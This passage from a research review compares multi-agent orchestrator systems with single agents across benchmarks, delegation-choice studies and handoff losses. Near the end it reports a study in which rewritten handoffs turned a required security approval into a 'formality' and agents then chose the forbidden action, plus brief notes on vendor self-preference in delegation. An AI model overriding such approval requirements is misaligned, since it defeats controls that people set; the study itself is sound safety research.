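| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | Hybrid, 51.1% |
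| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | Independent, 35.0% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | Hybrid, 34.6% |

Independent agents did worst on PlanCraft, where their success rate was 17.0%, 70.0% lower than the single agent's. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average relative change was −0.3%. That average is a poor guide to any particular task, because the gains on financial analysis and the losses on planning almost cancel out. Small differences in the table are also weak evidence. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so a single model's score on either is uncertain by about ±20 percentage points.

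The budgets were not fully equal. Kim and colleagues report an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every design. But centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, against 7.2 for single agents, and had about a third as many successes per token. Since the two had almost the same overall success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Their losses are more convincing because they had these extra tokens, but their gain on financial analysis is weaker evidence for dividing the work, since some of it may come from the extra tokens.

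Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict which design would do best. It identified the best design for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data, but when the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the model did not predict success rates on it well.

### What "error amplification" measures

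In the paper's most quoted figures, independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and an orchestrator limits this to 4.4-fold. These can't be ratios of failed tasks. The single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

Kim and colleagues call these numbers trace-level estimates. They analysed the tokens in the records of the runs to estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures between agents. A team can do a lot of this extra work and still complete the task.

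The paper's success rates give the ratios of failed tasks directly:

| Design | Success rate | Failure rate | Failures relative to single agent | Trace-level "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

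Independent agents failed 18% more tasks than a single agent, while the other three designs failed almost exactly as many as the single agent. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the ratio of team failures to single-agent failures, but only the independent design falls within it.

Even these ratios may leave out some of the data. The paper presents the success rates as covering all six benchmarks, but the single agent's 46.6% is exactly its average on four of them, excluding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Including those two raises the centralised ratio from 1.01 to about 1.03, which is too small a difference to change the conclusion.

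Trace-level amplification also explained little about which systems succeeded. In the paper's regression, its effect on performance was not statistically significant (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correction for the 19 terms tested. The test is weak anyway, because each design has the same amplification value across all models and benchmarks. The regression can therefore hardly separate amplification from anything else that differs between the five designs. Kim and colleagues conclude that other measures, such as efficiency, better explain the differences in performance.

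Kim and colleagues also report that designs in which agents check each other's work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. They measured these errors separately, with a checker for each benchmark. Fewer factual errors evidently did not mean fewer failures overall. A 22.7% reduction in failed tasks would have raised the success rate from 46.6% to about 59%, and no design came close to that.

The types of error changed more than the total did. Failures to use information that had already come up fell from 15.8–25.2% in the baseline to 8.3% with an orchestrator, and contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. But teams also made mistakes that a single agent can't make, such as misreading each other's messages or doing conflicting work, at a rate of 1.8% with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid design. The failure rate didn't change, as one would expect if splitting the work removes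 some errors and adds others. The averages can't show how many tasks had fewer errors and how many had more.

### Equal thinking on questions with several steps

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more tightly, but on a narrower kind of task. They used multi-hop questions from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Answering a multi-hop question requires combining several facts. They gave each system the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Prompts and final answers didn't count toward the limit.

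The single agent got the whole budget in one call. The main team had a planner that divided the question into steps, a series of workers that shared the budget equally, and an aggregator that put the answer together. Other teams worked on subtasks in parallel, took different roles such as solver and sceptic, or debated. Tran and Kiela tested four models from 2025: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the average accuracies at the two lowest budgets:

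| System | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Single agent told to analyse the question first | 33.7% | 36.6% |
| Planner and workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Different roles | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |

Tran and Kiela found that a single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best at every budget above 100 tokens. Most of the teams were ahead at 100 tokens, but that budget is too small for any of the systems to reason usefully. The differences at 500 tokens are small, and the single agent did not always lead. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% both in a debate and as a planner with workers.

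Although the budgets were equal, single agents generally used fewer thinking tokens than teams. In a single call, the Gemini models' visible reasoning stopped growing well below the limit, while a team's several calls produced more. Tran and Kiela therefore added the version that tells the model to analyse the question first, which mostly helped the Gemini models. Even with fewer tokens, single agents generally did as well as the teams or better, which is enough to show that the teams gained little on these questions.

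The result may not extend to long tasks. These are short questions, so the single agent has little material to lose track of.

### An audit of nine studies

*PACE*, published by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi in November 2026, sorts results from nine studies, including Kim and colleagues' and Tran and Kiela's, by the baseline each team was compared with. It covers 516 team configurations. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents that took several samples or had a matched budget, and did no better in 74% of these comparisons.

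The choice of baseline changed many conclusions. In 123 cases, a team beat a single answer from one model and was also compared with a baseline that combined several samples. The team's advantage disappeared against the combined baseline in 53 of those cases, but most of those 53 wins over a single answer had been small enough to be due to chance.

In all eight studies with a sampled or matched baseline, teams scored lower on average than single agents. The gap ranged from 0.7 points in Tran and Kiela to 7.3 points in a study by Zhang and colleagues. In the ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, which compared systems at roughly similar cost, teams were 2.0 points ahead. Against baselines that matched a stated resource, teams trailed by an average of only 1.2 points, so the better-controlled comparisons look more like a tie than a clear win for single agents.

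Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose these nine studies deliberately, so they are not a representative sample, and six were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems. Zhang and colleagues' study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and leaving it out reduces the average deficit to 2.9 points. Many of the systems are also debates, where every agent works on the whole problem, so the results are weaker evidence about an orchestrator that gives each specialist a different part.

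### What separates wins from losses

In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams did best on financial analysis and worst on Minecraft planning, though the two benchmarks have almost the same score for task complexity (0.407 and 0.419). The difference in results comes from whether the parts of the task depend on each other.

One planning task was to craft a wall. A single agent did it in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material into place and crafting the wall. The centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second handle the inventory and a third do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took a single step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added only messages. In financial analysis, the single agent searched for one thing after another and didn't search widely enough. The team assigned news, company filings and business operations to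 different agents. Each could finish without waiting for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

Splitting work can cause many more errors when the answer depends on combining evidence held by different agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with llama3.1:8b, a small open-weight model. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The five agents debated, used about 23,600 tokens and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Every agent mentioned all the evidence that it alone had been given on only 6% of the questions. Agents running a stronger model might share more, but a second small model, deepseek-r1:14b,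 did no better. It answered all 50 questions correctly with all the evidence and none when the evidence was split.

A team can do much better than a single agent that has too much to handle at once. In *Orchestrated Multi-Agents Sustain Accuracy Under Clinical-Scale Workloads Compared to a Single Agent* (2025), Klang and colleagues gave both kinds of system batches of clinical tasks. In batches of 80, the team got 65.3% right and the single agent 16.6%. This fits the theory that a fuller context makes each step less reliable. But the 80 tasks were already separate, so dividing them loses very little. An ordinary program might achieve much of the same gain without an orchestrator by giving the tasks to one model one at a time, each in a fresh context.

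Results also depend on who divides the task. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), whose study is one of the nine in the audit, found that teams scored 4.1 points lower on average than a single model that voted over five samples. But in the same study, an expert-designed division of the task raised the score from 57.0 to 96.5. Experts can divide a task where little information has to pass between the parts, while an orchestrator that has to find those boundaries itself may choose badly, as in the Minecraft example.

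A team also has less to gain if a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule made the right prediction in 15 of 16 cases on their two later benchmarks. But the 45% figure is less certain than it looks, because it rests on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many terms at once. A low score doesn't guarantee a gain either. Single agents scored well below 45% on both web research and command-line tasks, but adding an orchestrator made almost no difference on web research and lowered the success rate on command-line tasks by about a fifth.

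## How often does the orchestrator choose the wrong specialist?

An orchestrator can make four different mistakes when it decides whether, where and when to send work:

| Mistake | In the Lisbon example |
|---|---|
| Not delegating when it should | It quotes a room price from memory |
| Delegating when it doesn't need to | It asks another model to write the two-line reply |
| Choosing the wrong specialist | It uses general web search instead of the travel model |
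| Delegating too early | It asks a booking agent to reserve a room before the travel model has found one |

How often the orchestrator chooses the wrong specialist depends on the model, the task and what counts as a mistake. Most studies compare the orchestrator's choices with a reference, such as an expert's plan or a ranking of the specialists, but an orchestrator can depart from the reference and still get the right answer.

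### Scoring delegation against a plan

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, wrote a delegation plan for each of 166 office tasks, such as turning course data into a spreadsheet and slides. A plan sets out when to delegate, to what kind of specialist, and which part of the work. For 89 of the tasks, the plan calls for specialists. For the other 77, the orchestrator can work efficiently alone. This gives two rates:

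- The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks on which the orchestrator used no specialist.
- The over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 tasks on which it used at least one.

Hit scores measure whether the orchestrator delegated the right parts. Suppose the plan has four parts and the orchestrator delegates five, three of which match the plan. Its hit precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its hit recall is 3/4, or 75%. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 67%. Low precision can mean the orchestrator chose the wrong specialist or delegated something unnecessary, so these scores don't fully separate the two mistakes.

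Ding and colleagues tested eight models from mid-2026 and gave each a choice of specialists. They also ran each model as a single agent on the same tasks. The last two columns show the number of tasks on which the outcome changed.

| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Hit precision | Hit recall | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
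| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 52.7% | 25.2% | 26 | 9 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 46.7% | 48.6% | 20 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 16 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 32.4% | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 11 | 11 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 29.4% | 10.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.1% | 31.7% | 15 | 22 |
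| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 29.6% | 66.7% | 9 | 45 |

Models that rarely missed a useful delegation also tended to delegate when they didn't need to. GPT-5.6 Sol used specialists on almost everything, and its success rate fell by 21.7 percentage points. Of its 45 new failures, 33 happened because a specialist's faulty or unchecked output spread to the rest of the work.

Across all eight models, the option to delegate removed 130 errors and added 124, out of 1,328 pairs of runs. The orchestrator sometimes did the whole task itself, so delegation didn't cause all of these changes. For example, MiniMax-M3 turned 26 failures into successes but did the whole task itself in 24 of them, so those 24 must reflect chance or the different instructions.

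Unnecessary delegation often wastes money without making the answer wrong. In a literature review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash sensibly sent five topics to five research specialists, but then asked another specialist to write the report. That specialist took 70 steps, while the single agent finished the entire task in 51, and both versions succeeded. Ding and colleagues found 124 cases in which unneeded delegation raised the cost of a task that still succeeded.

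### Following the plan almost perfectly

Ding and colleagues also required DeepSeek-V4-Flash to follow the plans. Its under-delegation rate fell to 2.2% and its over-delegation rate to 1.3%, and its F1 score reached 92.5%. When it chose for itself among the same general-purpose specialists, its F1 score was 27.1%.

Although the orchestrator followed the plans, its success rate on the tasks where it delegated was almost the same as a single agent's. On the delegated tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps than the single agent but cost about 3.2 times as much.

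Departures from these plans are therefore a poor predictor of wrong answers. The plans were meant to let specialists work in parallel and keep the orchestrator's context short, so it makes sense that following them saved steps.

### Looking up colleagues' abilities

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of specialist more directly. It used 11 models available in April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model took a turn as the orchestrator and could delegate to any of the other ten. The 425 tasks came from the existing tests GAIA (research questions), τ-bench (customer service) and BFCL (calling software functions).

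Gao and colleagues first used a separate set of tasks to measure how often each model succeeded at seven skills, such as finding information and calculating. When an orchestrator delegated, a program inferred from the orchestrator's preceding steps which skill it was using. First-choice precision is the share of delegations that went to whichever other model had the best record on that skill.

The orchestrators worked under five conditions. In all but the first, they could also look up a colleague's profile during the task.

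| Information about colleagues | Delegations scored | First-choice precision |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Public claims, included in the instructions | 227 | 7.5% |
| Measured success rates, included in the instructions | 250 | 20.8% |
| Assessments by two other models, included in the instructions | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, available only by looking them up | 122 | 29.5% |

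Names alone helped little, since choosing at random among ten colleagues would give a precision of about 10%. Precision doubled to 29.5% when the orchestrators looked up the profiles, but they also delegated much less. Among the scored delegations, first choices fell from about 48 to 36 and other choices from about 291 to 86.

The look-up tool may not explain all of the improvement, because orchestrators that had it were also told when to delegate and when not to, while those with only names were not. The comparison with measured success rates in the instructions is cleaner because both groups had the same tool and guidance. Precision was 29.5% without the preloaded descriptions and 20.8% with them. Gao and colleagues suggest that a preloaded list may make orchestrators less likely to read the full profiles.

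Even at 29.5% precision, about seven in ten delegations went to a colleague other than the top-ranked one. Many of these may still have been reasonable choices, because the second-best colleague might be almost as good and some rankings are based on little data. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's record on following company policy comes from only 11 cases. The orchestrators also had instructions to consider cost, which the precision score doesn't measure.

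### Why better choices did not improve the results

Average quality hardly changed when orchestrators could look up profiles instead of seeing only names. It went from 40.7% to 40.8% on GAIA, from 69.5% to 69.4% on τ-bench and from 53.6% to 53.9% on BFCL.

The main reason is probably that the orchestrators seldom delegated. With the look-up tool, they delegated 0.19 times per task on GAIA, 0.06 times on BFCL and almost never on τ-bench. At the GAIA rate, a 15-point rise in precision means about three better choices per 100 tasks. If each raised the chance of success by 30 points, the overall success rate would rise by less than 1 point. The study could not detect such a small change, since the 95% interval for the effect on quality runs from −1.4 to +1.7 points.

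Results for individual models varied more. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40.6% to 57.1% on GAIA as its precision rose from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 4.5 points on the same test. Gao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

They also estimated how well the orchestrators could do with perfect delegation. They assumed that each orchestrator gave every whole task to the colleague with the best record on the main skill involved, and that this colleague did as well as its record suggests.

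| Test | Measured, names only | Perfect single-step delegation | Gap (points) | Gap if colleagues reach only 70% of their record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 26.9 | 15.2 |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31.3 | 19.0 |

This gap of 15 to 31 points is compatible with the flat results. The estimate assumes that the orchestrator delegates every task, but looking up profiles improved the choice of colleague on only a few delegations. The estimate also assumes that nothing gets lost in the handoff, although the colleague sees only the request. The last column shows how much of the gap remains if colleagues do considerably worse than their record.

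Much of the gap comes from replacing weak models with strong ones. On GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% and could reach 80% by delegating every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro already scored 93%, so delegation could barely improve its score. A developer with access to Gemini 3.1 Pro could give it the GAIA tasks without using an orchestrator.

### Preferences for particular models

Some orchestrators favoured models from their own vendor. GPT-5.5 sent 36.5% of its delegations to GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model in the group. That is 3.65 times the 10% expected from random choice, though it rests on only 52 delegations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose its sister model 1.85 times as often as expected, and Gemini 3 Flash 1.48 times. The Claude models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own vendor's other model less often than chance. Gao and colleagues did not test whether these preferences led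 to more wrong answers. A vendor's name might also affect how readily an orchestrator accepts a result.

It can be hard to tell whether an orchestrator favors one vendor's models or just strong models. In a test described in *ToolOrchestra* (2025), orchestrators could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or two smaller Qwen models, and were told to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time. But Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 73% of the time, even though it could have called the Qwen models.

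Models also differ greatly in how often they delegate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had agents review large collections of files without telling them whether to use sub-agents. GLM-5.3 used them in 74 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 61, but Claude Opus 5 never did. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), the share of runs with sub-agents ranged from about 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 89% for Claude Fable 5. The models that delegated most did not gain most from the setup, so the researchers attributed heavy delegation to the models' preferences. Changing only the orchestrator's model can therefore change how a system divides its work.

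### Routing by labels

Some systems use fixed rules instead of a model to choose a specialist. A rule might send every request containing the word "total" to a calculator. That rule would send the Lisbon request there before the system has found any prices to add up.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this kind on 26 short cases. Each case had a description and some labels, and the router had to choose between calling a tool, running code, dividing the task and reasoning without tools. The labels matched the description in 16 cases and were missing or misleading in the other 10.

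| Router | Labels match (16 cases) | Labels missing or misleading (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Same route every time | 25% | 20% |
| Rules based on keywords and labels | 100% | 0% |
| Simple text matching on the description | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The rules failed because they used the labels and ignored the description. Simple text matching, which compares the words of the description with examples for each route, also got all 10 misleading cases right, so avoiding these failures did not require a language model.

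The test has only 10 cases, so the 95% intervals are wide: 0% to 28% for the rules and 72% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen and colleagues also wrote the labels and correct answers, and designed the misleading cases as a worst case for keyword rules. The result therefore shows how such rules can fail but not how often they do in practice. The four routes are also types of action, so the test provides little evidence about choosing between two similar specialists.

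Developers have tried other ways to improve these decisions. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator to decide how to divide a task and which model gets each part. It scored 77.0% on average across 13 tests, about 16% above the strongest fixed workflow they compared it with. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) had a strong model delegate easy work to a small, cheap one. This cut the strong model's cost on long coding tasks by 67% with no loss in performance. Most of the saving came from a short instruction to keep the main coding work and delegate the rest.

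### Delegating too late, too early or not at all

In the office tasks, an orchestrator could often succeed without delegating. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, built a simulated company where an agent often can't complete a task alone. The company has 11 agents in six departments, and each agent can use only the tools its role permits. The agent that receives a request has to work out which other agents it needs, and those agents can delegate further. The best of 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks.

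In one case, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B sent an email and created a calendar event correctly. It then tried to update a help article on its own instead of asking the specialist that had the tools for it, so the article stayed unchanged. Some omissions are less clear, because all the operational agents could send emails and schedule meetings, but the expected procedure often assigned this work to a particular colleague. Some runs that failed for skipping that colleague may have broken the procedure even though the agent could do the work.

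The orchestrator sometimes chose the right specialist but called it at the wrong time. One agent asked a software tester to change a file on a branch, a separate copy of the code, that did not exist yet. The tester failed, and the first agent later created the branch but never repeated the request. In other tasks, a developer agent created a checklist and then asked the tester to create it, which failed because the file already existed.

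Yu and colleagues call delegation a central source of failure, but they describe delegation mistakes without counting them. Their other results are consistent with that view. The agent that maintains help articles did its part correctly 64.4% of the time when it received the task first, but only 34.4% when the task started with the human resources agent. They attribute much of the difference to missing or faulty handoffs, though the tasks also differed. On operational tasks with three stages, 77.3% of runs got the first stage right, 61.4% got the first two right, and 24.5% got all three right. Many failures at the last stage involved email and calendar tools, so poor delegation doesn't explain all of the drop.

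Even when the orchestrator chooses the right specialist at the right time, the answer can be wrong if the request leaves out something the specialist needs. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation could greatly reduce accuracy on questions about events after the orchestrator's training data ended. The same model did much better when it used the tools directly.

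## Does the request reach the specialist intact?

A specialist usually receives only what the orchestrator writes to it, so a mistake in the request can make the final answer wrong even if the specialist does its part perfectly. In November 2026, Stojanovska and colleagues measured how much accuracy a system can lose this way. They gave the same search tools to a single agent and to specialists working for an orchestrator, and tested both setups on the same questions.

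### The same search tools in four setups

Each question asked for facts that don't depend on each other, such as the release years of five books. The researchers tried four setups:

- With no tools, the model answered from memory.
- As a single agent, the model searched the web and opened pages itself.
- Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without search tools divided the question and sent every part to a specialist that had them.
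- Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer a part from memory if it knew the answer.

The orchestrator and its specialists always ran the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-30B-A3B. All four date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. The orchestrator saw only each specialist's final answer, not the searches behind it.

The four sets of questions covered the release years of books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, countries' economic growth, and the launch years of award-winning products. Each set had one version about facts from 2021 or earlier, which the models might have learned in training, and another about facts from 2025 or 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs (when their training data ended).

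Independent facts should suit delegation, and the delegated setups also had a larger search allowance. For five books, a single agent could make 10 searches, while an orchestrator could send 10 requests to specialists that could each make two searches. They still did no better on average:

| Setup | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
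| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Across the 32 combinations of model, question set and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. GPT-5 had the largest loss, on growth figures for 2025, where it got 89% right alone and 35% under forced delegation. On the 2019 figures for the same countries, its accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

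Qwen3 gained from forced delegation in six of its eight conditions: both versions of the growth and Nobel questions, the older books, and the recent products. Its accuracy on recent products rose by 25 percentage points. It often did badly alone, answering only 30% of the questions about growth in 2019 correctly, so it had more room to improve. Some of its gains are based on little data, since there were only 12 questions about recent Nobel Prizes.

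### A right answer to the wrong question

One of the books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the orchestrator, had training data that ended in September 2024, and it asked a specialist for the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met" instead. The specialist returned 2015, which is correct for the song but wrong for the novel. To find this error, someone has to compare the request with the user's original question, because the specialist answered the request correctly.

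The question's wording was partly to blame, because "the release year for each of the following" doesn't specify that the titles are books. The orchestrator could at least have inferred this from the other titles on the list, which were books, but a specialist that receives only one title can't.

A wrong request can also outweigh good evidence. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked the specialist for the most notable film or short film with that title. The specialist found the novel three times in its searches but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that year in its answer.

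To see how common such additions were, Stojanovska and colleagues had a language model compare the first request about each book with the user's question. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 specified the type of work, such as a novel or a film, in up to 98% of its requests about older books. When models added a type of work, they were right this often:

| Model | Older books, single agent | Older books, forced delegation | 2026 books, single agent | 2026 books, forced delegation |
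|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 93% | 63% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 58% | 28% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 82% | 69% | none added | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

Whenever an orchestrator added an author for a 2026 book, the author was wrong. There were only 100 of these books, and some models rarely added details, so a few of the percentages may be based on a handful of cases.

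Single agents also guessed wrong, but their guesses led to fewer wrong answers. Claude's additions for the 2026 books were all wrong in both setups, yet it got 90% of those books right when working alone and 81% under forced delegation. A single agent still has the user's question in its context when the search results come back, so it can check the results against the question and search again if they don't fit. GPT-5's accuracy on these 100 books fell from 91% alone to 60% under forced delegation, so delegation added errors on at least 31 books that it had got right alone.

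### Failed page visits that the orchestrator doesn't see

Websites often block automated visitors. They blocked 13% of the single agents' page visits, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. Single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation.

When a source refuses access, a single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the specialist reports it. In one case, an orchestrator told a specialist to take growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The specialist didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

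After a refusal, the gap between single agents and forced delegation was 19 points, much larger than the overall gap of 9 points on recent facts and about 1 point on older ones (the two 77% figures in the table are rounded). But the refusals affected different items in each setup, and some of those items may have been harder, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from unreported failures.

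### Correct answers questioned or requested again

Errors can also occur after the specialist has found the right answer. A specialist running gpt-oss-120b correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator had the year as 2022 and treated the specialist's answer as wrong.

Open disagreement of this kind was rare. Orchestrators challenged only 0.3% of correct answers about older facts and 0.2% about recent ones. They more often sent the same task again without comment, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about recent ones. GPT-5 did this for up to 54% of tasks about growth in 2019. Its accuracy on those questions was 97% to 98%, so the repeated requests mostly added time and expense. Repeating a request may also be a reasonable precaution when the orchestrator isn't shown where an answer came from.

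### Why the attempted fixes gave limited gains

Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling specialists to report any page they couldn't open. On the 2025 growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still about half its accuracy when working alone. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%. There were only 30 questions, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

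They also told models not to repeat a search with only the wording changed. The share of repeated searches fell slightly for Qwen3, from 19.4% to 17.7%, and rose for GPT-5, from 4.4% to 6.6%.

When a specialist reports a blocked page, the orchestrator has a reason to try something else, but it has no search tools, so it can only write another request. Stricter rules would have drawbacks too. A ban on added details might have prevented the request for the song, but it would also have blocked a useful detail in another case, where the orchestrator correctly added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring* and so helped the specialist find the right book. An orchestrator that had to accept every answer would keep the correct year for *A Gathering of Shadows*, but it would also accept the specialists' mistakes. Sending back the full record of each search would avoid these losses, but it would fill the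 orchestrator's context with the material that delegation is meant to keep out.

### Missing details in requests for software

The song request went wrong because the orchestrator added something false, but an orchestrator can also leave out information it has. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for businesses, such as one that checks contracts against company policy. An orchestrator interviews a simulated customer, then delegates the programming to a coding specialist, which receives only the task and context the orchestrator writes out.

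The finished agent receives each document in a field called "file_data", and the orchestrator's instructions include this exact name. In one build, however, Claude Opus 4.8 told the specialist that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The specialist wrote code that tried three other names, so the finished agent never read the contracts it was supposed to check.

Srivastava and colleagues looked for this kind of loss in 292 builds by seven models. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator had the field name but didn't pass it on. The rate was 23% on the three of seven tasks that involved attached documents. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 builds each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18, and gpt-oss-120b in 8 of 18.

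Contract checkers averaged 0.18 out of 1 when the orchestrator had left out the name, and 0.44 otherwise. Other mistakes probably explain part of that gap, because weaker models left out the name more often.

These look like added errors too. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their developers' own coding software, where the agent that reads the specification also writes the code. The agent read the attachments in all 54 of those builds. Some of the builds used many more tokens, so the comparison was not made on equal budgets.

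The true rate of lost details is probably higher. A field name is easy to search for, but an orchestrator can also leave out a business rule or something the customer said, and those omissions are much harder to detect.

### Requirements that turn into suggestions

A request can mention every relevant fact and still mislead the specialist about what to do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which some action must wait. For example, a company must not send a summary to a supplier until its security team approves, and the approval is missing. One model call identifies the restriction, a second writes a handoff, and a third chooses an action without seeing the full policy. One handoff described the approval as "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The third call acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send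 the summary anyway.

The researchers wrote the handoffs in different ways and included only cases in which the first call had correctly identified the restriction:

| How the handoff treated the restriction | Restriction weakened | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
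| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Sun and colleagues set up each kind of rewriting on purpose, so these rates don't show how often ordinary orchestrators weaken a restriction. They also told the acting agent to trust the handoff and not to treat a caveat alone as a reason to stop, which makes forbidden actions more likely. Across all conditions, the restriction weakened in 16.2% of runs with Qwen3.5-397B but 70.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its non-thinking mode.

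When the researchers restored a full description of the restriction to 64 handoffs, nearly all of which had weakened it, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The description stated that the action must stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do in the meantime. In a related test, adding only an explicit instruction to stop reduced the rate from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left it at 73.4%. The handoff therefore needs to state that the restriction is binding, not just that an approval is missing.

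Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%. But it didn't change the handoffs, so another agent reading them without that instruction could still make the mistake.

### Which losses could better wording cure?

Better wording could prevent many of the losses in the last two studies, because the orchestrator or the reviewer already had the information. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 advice to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

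Copying exact details is safer than rewording them, however carefully. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding specialist the specification as a file, so the orchestrator can't lose a field name by paraphrasing it. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over unfinished work, includes an example note that separates facts, such as the changed files and the latest test result, from the previous agent's account.

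Clearer wording wouldn't have fixed the request for the song, which was already clear and self-contained but described the wrong song. A system could send the user's exact words with each request, so the specialist could see that the orchestrator had guessed the song. Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test this, and it might not be enough, since one specialist kept looking for a film after its searches had found the novel three times.

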